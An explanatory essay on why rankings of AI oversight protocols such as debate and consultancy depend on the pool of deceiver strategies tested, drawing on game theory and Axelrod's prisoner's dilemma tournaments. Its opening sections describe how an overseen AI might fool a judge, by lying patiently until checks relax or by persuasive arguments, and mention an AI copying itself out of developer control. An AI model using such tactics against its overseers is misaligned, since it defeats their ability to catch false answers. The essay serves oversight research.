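# Why oversight protocol rankings may depend on the population of opposing strategies

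## What a ranking of oversight protocols measures

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge, human or AI, evaluates the output of a stronger AI. When developers train an AI system, people, or models standing in for them, rate its answers, and training pushes the system towards answers that rate well. Once the system knows more than its raters, it can get a good rating with an answer that merely sounds right. Scalable oversight is the search for procedures that still work in this situation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines a protocol as a way to turn a weaker judge's supervision into a training signal for a highly capable AI. A developer could also run a protocol after training, to catch a false answer before anybody relies on it.

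*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists seven proposed oversight protocols. Researchers usually compare protocols by running each one on questions where the experimenter knows the right answer and an AI sometimes argues for a wrong one. The experimenter therefore has to choose deceivers, which are strategies the overseen AI uses to try to make the judge accept a false or harmful output. This choice can decide which protocol wins. Two teams that chose different deceivers could test the same protocols with the same judge, make no mistakes, and publish opposite rankings.

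### Debate and consultancy

The best-known protocol is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge picks a winner. Each AI aims only to win. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one AI answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to compare the two places in full, because the debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. The protocol depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

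Experimenters usually tell the debaters which answers to defend. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could read the story and show the judge short verified quotations from it. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round. In a debate like this, the deceiver's strategy is how the debater with the wrong answer argues.

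In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question the consultant before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate, with an even chance that the consultant has to defend the wrong answer. They meant it as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, where a rater also hears from one unreliable expert whom nobody contradicts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position. Michael and colleagues found that, with human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, but they found no difference between the two protocols when GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

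That even chance is a choice about how often the judge faces a deceiver, and other researchers have chosen differently. In open consultancy, the consultant picks the answer it will defend. In Kenton and colleagues' version, it picked the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) brought the same freedom to debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second AI may agree or disagree with it. They argue that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. The share of false answers, and the reason for them, can therefore change a great deal while the judge's procedure stays the same.

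### The score table

Most experiments on debate report judge accuracy, the share of questions that the judge gets right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think this is the wrong measure. If the AI chose its answer freely and the judge always believed it, accuracy would be very high because current models mostly answer truthfully, but there would be no oversight. They instead compare two runs of a protocol, one in which the AI argues for the true answer and one in which it argues for the false one. If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying AI with probability 0.6, the protocol scores log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

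The percentage of deceptive answers that a protocol catches is a simpler score, and it is enough to show how rankings behave. A judge who rejected everything would catch every deceptive answer, so we assume that the protocols below reject honest answers equally often. The invented score table below gives the score of each of three protocols against each of three deceivers. The crude liar makes false statements that a quick check exposes, the patient liar stays honest until the judge has stopped checking closely, and the persuader relies on arguments that sound good.

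| Invented figures: % of deceptive answers caught | Crude liar | Patient liar | Persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 95 | 20 | 50 |
| Protocol B | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| Protocol C | 70 | 30 | 80 |

The judge is the same throughout, which matters because a different judge can also change the rows. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges made no comparable gain in most settings.

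To get from a row to a single number, one needs a pool: a set of deceivers together with a weight for each. Write *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ for a protocol's scores against the crude liar, the patient liar and the persuader, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ for the weights, which add up to 1. The protocol's average score is then

*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃.

With equal weights, C comes first with 60, ahead of A with 55 and B with 53.3. Suppose two more teams each add a deceiver that behaves exactly like the crude liar, even if its prompt looks different. An entrant that behaves the same as an existing one is called a clone. The crude liar's behavior now has three fifths of the weight, which moves A from second place to first. If both new entrants had been clones of the patient liar instead, B would have moved from last to first.

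| Average score (invented figures) | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each deceiver | 55 | 53.3 | 60 | C |
| Two extra crude liars | 71 | 56 | 64 | A |
| Two extra patient liars | 41 | 54 | 48 | B |

The protocols and the figures in the score table are unchanged. The example also works with one clone instead of two. One extra crude liar puts A ahead of C by 65 to 62.5, and one extra patient liar puts B ahead of C by 53.75 to 52.5.

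This can happen without anyone cheating. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in the testing of AI systems generally. Tasks that look different may test the same skill. If a suite contains too many of them, the average favours systems that have that skill, and evaluators can detect the bias only afterwards.

### When the order cannot change

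If one protocol does better than another against every deceiver in the table, it has the higher average under any weights, because the gap between the two averages is a weighted average of the gaps in each column, all of which are positive. Game theorists call this relation between protocols domination. Karlin and Peres (2015), in the textbook draft *Game Theory, Alive*, require only that one row be at least as good as the other in every column. A protocol that meets this weaker condition may have the same average as the other, but never a lower one.

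When neither of two protocols dominates the other, meaning each beats the other against at least one deceiver, either can rank higher if the right deceiver gets enough weight. Protocol A is 35 points better than B against the crude liar and 5 points better against the persuader, while B is 35 points better against the patient liar. A therefore leads exactly when 35*w*₁ + 5*w*₃ is larger than 35*w*₂. All three protocols in the invented table can come first, because each is the best of the three against one deceiver.

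A protocol can also be unable to rank first under any weights even though no single rival beats it in every column. Suppose a fourth protocol catches 60% of the crude liar's deceptive answers, 40% of the patient liar's and 60% of the persuader's. None of A, B and C beats it in all three columns, so it can outrank any one of them under some weights. But the midpoint between B's scores and C's is 65, 42.5 and 62.5, which is higher in every column, so at least one of B and C always has a higher weighted average than the fourth protocol.

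However, a protocol's domination covers only the three deceivers in the table, and the protocol may lose to a fourth that nobody has tried.

### When the AI chooses the deceiver

So far the experimenter has chosen the weights. An AI that was trying to deceive, and knew which protocol it faced, would choose its own strategy. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. Here the AI's best response is the patient liar against A or C and the persuader against B. A protocol's floor is its score against the AI's best response, which is 20 for A, 45 for B and 30 for C. Ranking by floor gives B, C, A, the reverse of the order in the pool with extra crude liars. Adding clones doesn't change a floor, and adding a new deceiver can lower it but never raise it.

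If every deceptive answer that gets through is a loss to the overseer and an equal gain to the AI, the table describes a zero-sum game. The overseer picks a row and the AI picks a column. Neither has a choice that stays best once the other responds. If the overseer uses B, the AI does best as the persuader. Against the persuader, the overseer does best with C. The AI then switches to the patient liar, and the overseer goes back to B.

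The solution is a randomised strategy, which picks among the fixed ones with set probabilities. Karlin and Peres explain it with a game in which Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right, and Chooser picks a hand and keeps what she finds. If she always picks the same hand, Hider can leave her with nothing. If she picks the left hand with probability 2/3, she wins 2/3 of a coin on average whatever he does. Similarly, an overseer who applies B to a random four fifths of questions and C to the rest catches 62% of the crude liar's deceptive answers, 50% of the patient liar's and 52% of the persuader's. This mixture catches at least 50% against each of the three, five points more than the best single protocol guarantees, provided the AI can't tell in advance which protocol it will face.

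A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly randomised, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and finitely many fixed strategies has at least one. In the equilibrium of the coin game, Hider uses his left hand with probability 2/3, which limits his average loss to 2/3 of a coin however Chooser plays. Chooser can guarantee herself an average gain of the same amount. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the guaranteed gain and the guaranteed limit on loss are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

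The original case for debate also concerns equilibrium, but between two debaters rather than between an overseer and an AI. Irving and colleagues hope that, if lies are harder to tell than to refute, both debaters will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. Experiments have mostly not measured play at equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues prompted existing models to play the roles, and they caution that this is weak evidence about how debate would work as a training method, since the theory offers guarantees only for debaters whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged. A protocol's score against a prompted deceiver covers one opposing strategy, and it may be far from the score against the deceiver that training would produce.

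### Four ways to rank

There are four main ways to turn results like these into a ranking, and the people who favour each want something different from it.

- Those who rank by average score against a pool want to know which competitor does best against a typical opponent, as Robert Axelrod did in his 1980s tournaments of a repeated game, where the field of entries was, according to Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, especially favourable to the winner.
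- Those who rank by evolutionary stability want a strategy that lasts, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare newcomer can displace it.
- Those who rank by equilibrium weighting want the results themselves to set the weights, so that, as Balduzzi and colleagues require, adding clones makes no difference.
- Those who rank by worst case want a guarantee against whichever deceiver suits a protocol least, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who used averages in their own benchmark, recommend looking at worst cases in future because a single piece of vulnerable code that slips through could let an AI copy itself out of its developer's control.

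## Ranking by average score: the prisoner's dilemma tournaments

Researchers have tested ranking by average score most thoroughly in computer tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players play many rounds, and in each round they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In any single round a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect get only a third as many points as two who always cooperate.

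Researchers have been rerunning the prisoner's dilemma tournaments for more than forty years with different entrants, rules and random numbers, so there is good evidence on what it takes to change a ranking based on average scores. The game is not a model of oversight, though, because both players can do well in it, whereas an overseer loses whatever a deceiver gains.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

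In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes two tournaments that he organised. For the first, game theorists sent in fourteen programs. Every program played 200 moves against each of the others, against a copy of itself, and against Random, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Axelrod ran the round robin five times and ranked the programs by average points per game. Two programs that always cooperate with each other score 600 points each, and two that always defect score 200 each.

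The simplest program, Tit for Tat, won with an average of 504 points. Submitted by Anatol Rapoport, it cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Tit for Tat can't outscore its opponent in any game, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It came first because both players tended to score well in its games.

The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect (he ignored defections in the last few moves). They averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. Since nice programs scored about 600 against one another, their order depended on their scores against the other programs, mostly on those against two that Axelrod called kingmakers.

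Downing was the more important kingmaker. It estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection, then chose whatever would score highest in the long run. It initially assumed that its opponent was unresponsive, so it defected on its first two moves, and most games went badly after that. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full score table. (Amnon Rapoport, the lead author, is not the Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) Tit for Tat scored 597 against Downing, and the runner-up scored 601. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309.

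Axelrod then circulated his analysis and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62, from six countries, and added Random again. Entrants didn't know how long the games would be. Each pair played five games, of 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves. Anybody could have submitted Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again.

### The case for the average score

Entrants can use the average score over a pool to learn what does well against the programs people actually write, without knowing which ones they will face. Tit for Tat's second victory is good evidence that such an average can identify a strategy whose success lasts. The second field was more than four times as large, and its entrants had read why Tit for Tat won the first time and could try to design something better.

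Axelrod also checked whether the result depended on the mix of entrants. He found that a program's scores against just five opponents, which he called representatives, were enough to predict its overall score. In points per move, the prediction was

0.795 + 0.202*a* + 0.198*b* + 0.110*c* + 0.072*d* + 0.086*e*,

where *a* to *e* are the program's scores against the representatives, named S6, Revised State Transition, Ruler, Tester and Tranquilizer. The formula had an R² of 0.979, meaning that it accounted for about 98% of the variation in overall scores. When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament and fitted the same five predictors to the new scores, they got 0.957. They also found that adding further opponents to the five improved the prediction only slightly. A large pool may therefore contain far fewer distinct tests than it has members, and a small panel can stand in for it. However,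 the formula predicts the average over this particular pool, and it offers no guarantee about a pool with different members.

Axelrod then used the five representatives to construct six hypothetical tournaments. Each representative stood for part of the field, and a sixth part covered whatever the five left unexplained. In each tournament he made a different part five times as large, much like adding many copies of one strategy. The scores in these tournaments correlated with the actual scores at between 0.82 and 0.96. Tit for Tat won five of the six and came second in the other.

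His last check was what he called an ecological simulation, in which successful programs become more common. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the population that uses program *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼ the score of program *i* against program *j*. The average score of program *i* is then *f*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, and its share in the next generation is proportional to *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. This helps with a weakness of the plain average, which counts points won from a very weak program as much as points won from a strong one. As the weak programs die out, points won from them stop counting. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations, then ran out of programs to exploit and was extinct by generation 1,000. Tit for Tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

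### How much was luck

Some programs make random choices, so the same field can produce different winners. Axelrod played each pairing five times, which leaves a lot of room for luck. The code for the first tournament is lost, but the entries to the second survive in Fortran, an early programming language. Knight and colleagues got them running again with minimal changes and replayed the tournament 25,000 times, using Axelrod's five game lengths.

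Tit for Tat won about 63% of the reruns, Otto Borufsen's entry (file name k42r) won about 31%, and seven other programs shared the rest. One of the seven, Robert Leyland's, won 0.8% of the reruns, although it had finished 49th in the original tournament. Tit for Tat's win is the most famous result in this literature, but there was more than a one in three chance that a different program would have won with another draw of random numbers.

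Luck mattered because the leaders' scores were so close. Over all the reruns, Tit for Tat averaged 2.878 points per move and k42r 2.861, and even the twelfth program had 2.791. Forty of the 63 programs changed places from Axelrod's published order, most by one to three positions. The bottom of the ranking hardly changed, and the same program came last.

Danny Champion's entry fell from second place to twelfth, a change too large to attribute to luck. It beat the current second- and third-place programs in only one of the 25,000 reruns. Knight and colleagues found a bug in its code, a counter that did not reset between games, and ran a corrected version. They suspect that Axelrod may have used a different version from the one that survives. A ranking can evidently also depend on how the entrants were implemented.

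Luck is the easiest of these problems to fix, since an experimenter can repeat the games until the averages settle. But those averages still depend on the choice of opponents.

### Who entered

Axelrod proved that, if games are likely to go on long enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. A player who faces a program that always defects should defect from the first move. James Friedman's entry, usually called Grim, cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects forever. If the game continues with probability *w* after each move, always cooperating with Grim gives an expected score of 3/(1 − *w*), while always defecting gives 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which is lower whenever *w* is above one half. In that case, no first move is best against both opponents.

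Two programs that nobody submitted to the first tournament would have scored higher in that field than Tit for Tat, which averaged 504 points. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its opponent has defected twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to people as an example of how to submit a program, and it would have averaged 532. The other, a version of Downing that began with a more optimistic assumption, would have averaged 542.

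Both programs did enter the second tournament, and neither did well. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted Tit for Two Tats, which finished 24th. Two people submitted the revised Downing, which finished in the bottom half. The opposition had changed. Some entrants had concluded from Axelrod's analysis that their programs should be nice and forgiving, and others that there would now be forgiving programs to exploit. One of the exploiters, Tester, defects on the first move. If the opponent retaliates, Tester cooperates and then plays Tit for Tat. If not, it cooperates twice and from then on defects on every other move. Since Tester never defects twice running, Tit for Two Tats never retaliates, and it ends up averaging 1.5 points per move while Tester averages 4. Tester itself came only 46th, but it still lowered Tit for Two Tats' overall score.

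Removing an entrant can affect a ranking as much as adding one. Tit for Tat's win in the first tournament depended on the presence of one of its fifteen opponents, Downing. Rudy Nydegger's program came third, having scored only 158 against Downing. If Downing's column is deleted from the score table, Nydegger's program averages 509 and Tit for Tat averages 498.

The result of the second tournament was much harder to change. Knight and colleagues took 209 strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of programs for the game, and added them to the original 63 in every possible group of one to four, making nearly 79 million different sets of entrants.

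| Newcomers added | Number of fields | Tit for Tat wins | k42r wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% |

These shares and the 63% from the reruns measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that a newcomer usually helps Tit for Tat. The 63% is a share of repeats of one field, and luck decided many of those repeats. The table counts each field once, and its scores come from matches that Knight and colleagues repeated 250 times, which should remove most of the luck.

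One newcomer seldom changes the winner because k42r has to make up its whole deficit against that one opponent. Tit for Tat's lead over k42r averaged only 0.017 points per move, but across 63 opponents that adds up to about 1.1 points. To overtake, k42r has to score about 1.1 points per move more than Tit for Tat against the newcomer. This is a big difference in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, and only 31 of the 209 newcomers put k42r in first place. Several newcomers together can make up the difference, which fits the fall to 61%. The recovery to 75% with four newcomers doesn't fit, and Knight and colleagues don't explain it. The newcomers themselves won less than 2% of the fields, however many were added.

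Adding a larger group of outsiders did displace Tit for Tat. In 2012 Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament of 19 strategies to test the newly discovered zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores. According to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, the winner on average score was ZDGTFT-2, a generous member of this family. It always cooperates after its opponent cooperates. After its opponent defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it had cooperated on that move and 1/4 if it had also defected. Tit for Two Tats came third. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second field, ZDGTFT-2 won, k42r came second and Tit for Tat came fourth. Most of the original programs kept roughly the same order among themselves.

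Finally, Knight and colleagues put all 272 programs into one tournament. The best of Axelrod's entries was now k42r, in 16th place. It plays much like Tit for Tat but can break out of a run of mutual retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile, and if so switches to defecting. Knight and colleagues think these mechanisms may have been of little use in 1980, when the field was very cooperative. Programs in the second tournament cooperated on 75% of moves on average. Many entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won before and had written programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Knight and colleagues conclude that this high level of cooperation favoured Tit for Tat. Axelrod had suggested that part of its success might come from other programs being written in anticipation of it.

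The outcome of the ecological simulation also depends on the starting population. In his review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore points out that Tit for Tat was the most common survivor but ended with only a little over a sixth of the population. Axelrod had started all 63 programs with equal shares. When the economist Bruce Linster tried many other starting shares, Tit for Tat was the most common survivor only about a quarter of the time. Linster also simulated a population of all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play. From a wide variety of starting shares, Grim, which always defects once its opponent has defected, took over more than half of that population.

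Binmore's figures are strong evidence against the claim that Tit for Tat is the best strategy in general. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it was a good choice for Axelrod's field, because many of Linster's starting shares may look nothing like a field that people would submit. Tit for Tat did better in the six hypothetical tournaments, but they covered a much narrower range of populations.

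Entrants can also set the weights deliberately. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes a 2004 anniversary tournament that allowed several entries per participant. A team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs, about a quarter of the field. These recognised one another and colluded to raise the score of a favoured member, and the team took the top three places. An accomplice can do this by cooperating on every move while the favoured program defects and earns 5 points per move. The plain average rewards this collusion, which has nothing to do with playing well against other teams' programs. A rating that counted identical entries only once would weaken the effect.

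### Programs trained on the pool

Eleven of the fifteen programs that finished ahead of k42r in the field of 272 were not designed by hand. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes how they were made. The program that came first is a lookup table with a fixed reply for each of the 64 combinations of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two moves. Harper and colleagues chose the replies using an evolutionary algorithm. By default, the algorithm starts with 40 candidate programs, plays each of them against the library's strategies many times, keeps the ten with the best scores, and makes new candidates by altering and recombining them. It repeats this for 500 generations.

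In a tournament of 176 strategies that Harper and colleagues repeated 50,000 times, trained strategies took the top eleven places, and Tit for Tat never won. But they had trained against largely the same opponents they faced in the tournament, so their high averages mainly show that training had fitted them to that pool. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings will depend on the pool of opponents. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had already criticized a milder version of this problem, in which researchers introduce a new strategy and also choose its opponents.

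Some evidence suggests that the trained programs learned more than the quirks of their training opponents. Most of them trained on an earlier version of the library that lacked several of the strategies they later beat. They also stayed on top when Knight and colleagues added Axelrod's original entrants, most of which had no counterpart in the library. But more than three quarters of that field still came from the library, and the additions moved Omega Tit for Tat, a hand-designed program, from 12th place in the library's own tournament to third.

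We would need to test the trained strategies against strong programs that nobody had used in training to settle how general their ability is. The same question comes up whenever someone tunes a method against a pool of opponents and then reports its average score against that pool.

### The rules

Noise harms Tit for Tat more than any other rule change. Suppose two copies of it are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates on the next move, the first retaliates for that, and so on. Each now alternates between 5 and 0 points, averaging 2.5 per move instead of 3. A second accident can leave both defecting, for 1 point each per move, until a third ends the mutual defection. Axelrod had seen the same pattern without noise in a game between Tit for Tat and Joss, a program that copies Tit for Tat but occasionally defects at random. After two of Joss's random defections, both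 programs kept defecting, and they finished with 236 and 241 points, when steady cooperation would have earned each 600.

When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves in Axelrod's second field, the ranking changed substantially, and several programs moved from the middle to the top. k42r dropped to tenth but still finished ahead of Tit for Tat. Knight and colleagues add that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since the entrants might have written different programs if they had known about the noise.

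Noise didn't hurt all of Axelrod's entrants. In the field of 272, the best of them ranked 16th without noise, fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. The amount of noise can also matter. In Harper and colleagues' tournaments, a hand-designed program called DBS, which tries to tell accidents from intentional defections, came first three quarters of the time with 5% noise but didn't win with 1%.

The length of the games affects the rankings because retaliation needs time to work. Glynatsi and Knight ran 45,686 tournaments with random fields drawn from 195 strategies. Some tournaments had a fixed length, some had noise, some ended at random, and some had both noise and a random ending. The trained programs led in the fixed-length tournaments without noise, where Tit for Tat typically finished about a third of the way down. None of the top fifteen strategies in those tournaments were in the top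 fifteen in noisy tournaments or in those that ended at random.

Some of this comes from extreme settings. The chance that a game ended after any given move could be anything from 0 to 1, so many games lasted only a move or two, and programs that mostly defect did best. They no longer dominated when Glynatsi and Knight looked only at tournaments where that chance was below 10%. The noise could also exceed 50%, and a program then does the opposite of what its author intended more often than not. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) concludes from a study of the same size that no single strategy yet does well across diverse tournaments.

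Rapoport and colleagues examined the effect of the format by dividing the first tournament's fifteen programs into three groups of five and sending the winner of each group to a final, as in many sports. Using the original score table, they worked through all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42% of the time, but won only 11% of the tournaments. The program that originally came second won 30%, and the one that came sixth won 25%.

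I would not read much into who wins those finals. --

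## Ranking by stability: can a strategy resist every newcomer?

Axelrod's ecological simulation let successful programs multiply, but no new program could enter after it began. An evolutionarily stable strategy must also survive newcomers. To test a strategy, one starts with a population in which nearly everyone uses it and tries every possible newcomer against it. The main attraction of ranking this way is that nobody has to pick a pool of opponents.

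In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) trace the idea to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who wanted to explain why fighting animals often hold back. The animals don't need to reason about strategy, as long as strategies with higher scores leave more copies. Among people, imitation can have the same effect.

### Two conditions and an equation

Write *V*(*i*, *j*) for the score of strategy *i* against strategy *j*. Suppose that players meet at random, that a small share ε of them play a newcomer *j*, and that the rest play *i*. The residents outscore the newcomers if

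(1 − ε)[*V*(*i*, *i*) − *V*(*j*, *i*)] + ε[*V*(*i*, *j*) − *V*(*j*, *j*)] > 0.

Because ε is small, the second bracket matters only if the first is zero. As Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, explain, *i* is therefore evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions for every other strategy *j*:

1. *V*(*i*, *i*) ≥ *V*(*j*, *i*). No newcomer does better against the residents than they do against each other.
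2. If *V*(*i*, *i*) = *V*(*j*, *i*), then *V*(*i*, *j*) > *V*(*j*, *j*). If a newcomer ties on the first condition, the residents must do better against it than it does against its own copies.

The first condition means that everyone playing *i* is a Nash equilibrium. The second applies when there is a tie, as in the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals want something worth 2 points. A Hawk takes it from a Dove, who gets nothing. Two Doves average 1 point each, and two Hawks average −1 each because they injure one another. Neither pure strategy is stable, since a lone Hawk does better among Doves than the Doves do, and a lone Dove does better among Hawks than the Hawks do. Playing Hawk half the time and Dove the other half is stable. Every strategy averages 0.5 against this mix, so stability depends on the second condition. The mix meets it by averaging −0.5 against a Hawk, where another Hawk would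 average −1, and 1.5 against a Dove, where another Dove would average 1.

The two conditions leave out how the population changes over time. The usual model of that is the replicator equation, a continuous-time version of the rule in Axelrod's ecological simulation. With *x*ᵢ and *f*ᵢ again standing for the share and average score of strategy *i*, and *f̄* for the average score of the whole population,

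d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

A strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far it scores above the average, and shrinks if it scores below. A share of zero stays at zero, so modellers have to introduce newcomers separately. Under this equation, a population close to an evolutionarily stable strategy returns to it. Some mixtures that fail the two conditions for evolutionary stability also attract nearby populations.

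### Tit for Tat against defectors

In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game continues with probability *w* after each move. Tit for Tat's choice depends only on its opponent's last move, so the opponent is always in one of two situations, with Tit for Tat about to cooperate or about to defect. At least one best response makes the same choice whenever a situation recurs, which leaves three candidates. Always cooperating and always defecting each earn the same against Tit for Tat as against Grim, so permanent defectors do no better than cooperators as long as *w* is at least 1/2. The third candidate alternates, starting with a defection, and earns 5/(1 − *w*²).

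Two copies of Tit for Tat earn 3/(1 − *w*) each. A strategy that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns no more than that against Tit for Tat if 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5. This requires *w* to be at least 2/3, which means games last at least three moves on average. When *w* is that high, no newcomer can do better against Tit for Tat than Tit for Tat does against itself. Axelrod called a strategy with this property collectively stable.

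It is still not evolutionarily stable. The table gives the expected scores when *w* is 0.9 and games last ten moves on average.

| Score of the row strategy against: | Tit for Tat | Unconditional cooperator | Permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Permanent defector | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Without defectors, Tit for Tat and unconditional cooperation score the same, so Tit for Tat fails the second condition. Selection favours neither, and in a finite population the share of unconditional cooperators can rise by chance (drift). Suppose a few permanent defectors arrive when Tit for Tat's share is *t* and the rest are unconditional cooperators. Each defector earns 14*t* + 50(1 − *t*) on average, while the residents earn 30. The defectors earn more, and so spread, when *t* is below 20/36, or about 56%.

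Under the replicator equation, a few defectors entering a mix of Tit for Tat and unconditional cooperators take over only if Tit for Tat starts below one ninth of the population. Tit for Tat earns 9 points against a defector and an unconditional cooperator earns none, so Tit for Tat gains on the unconditional cooperators while the defectors spread. If the two cooperative strategies start with half the population each, defectors peak at under 3% and then die out, leaving Tit for Tat with about 62%.

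*The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001) describes a simulation of these three strategies by Young and Foster, in which drift eventually destroyed cooperation even when almost everyone started with Tit for Tat.

### Newcomers that arrive together

A resident strategy can also lose ground without the luck that drift depends on. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) reached the conclusion in their title, *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, by considering more than one newcomer at a time.

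In their example, as Bendor and Swistak retell it, Tit for Two Tats enters a population of Tit for Tat and earns the same as the residents, because neither strategy ever defects first. Then a few players arrive using Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects on the first move and afterwards copies its opponent. Tit for Tat retaliates, and the two take turns defecting for the rest of the game, which earns Tit for Tat about 23.7 points when *w* is 0.9. Tit for Two Tats does not retaliate against the first defection, so both players cooperate from then on and it earns 27. Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats do equally well against everyone else, so Tit for Two Tats earns more overall however few suspicious players there are. This happens whenever *w* is above 2/3, the same range in which Tit for Tat resists alternating defectors.

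If games last long enough, every strategy that doesn't randomise is vulnerable to a similar pair of newcomers. However the residents reply to an unexpected move, a different reply would earn more against some third strategy. A newcomer that gives that different reply but otherwise behaves like the residents will tie with them until the third strategy appears, and then overtake them.

The argument relies on behaviour that stays hidden until somebody provokes it. If players sometimes make mistakes, they provoke each other by accident and reveal the hidden differences. Boyd showed in a follow-up, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, that a strategy without randomisation can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Permanent defection meets this condition, but Tit for Tat doesn't,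 because after a single accidental defection by its partner it would earn more by forgiving than by starting a run of retaliation.

### A weaker kind of stability

Axelrod had claimed that Tit for Tat was evolutionarily stable, but Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that no strategy of its kind was. Much of the disagreement was about definitions. Kuhn (2025) compares four of them in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*. All four require that no newcomer *j* do better against the residents *i* than the residents do against each other, but they differ in how they treat newcomers that tie.

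| Definition | Further requirement if *j* ties | Can a strategy meet it in the repeated game? |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | None | Yes |
| Bendor and Swistak | *V*(*i*, *j*) ≥ *V*(*j*, *j*) | Yes |
| Maynard Smith | *V*(*i*, *j*) > *V*(*j*, *j*) | No |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | *V*(*i*, *k*) ≥ *V*(*j*, *k*) for every third strategy *k* | No |

Under Bendor and Swistak's definition, a strategy is stable if its residents survive a small group of newcomers when the population follows the replicator equation, even if they don't eliminate the group. Too many strategies meet this definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry, if the future matters enough, there are stable strategies for every level of cooperation from none to complete.

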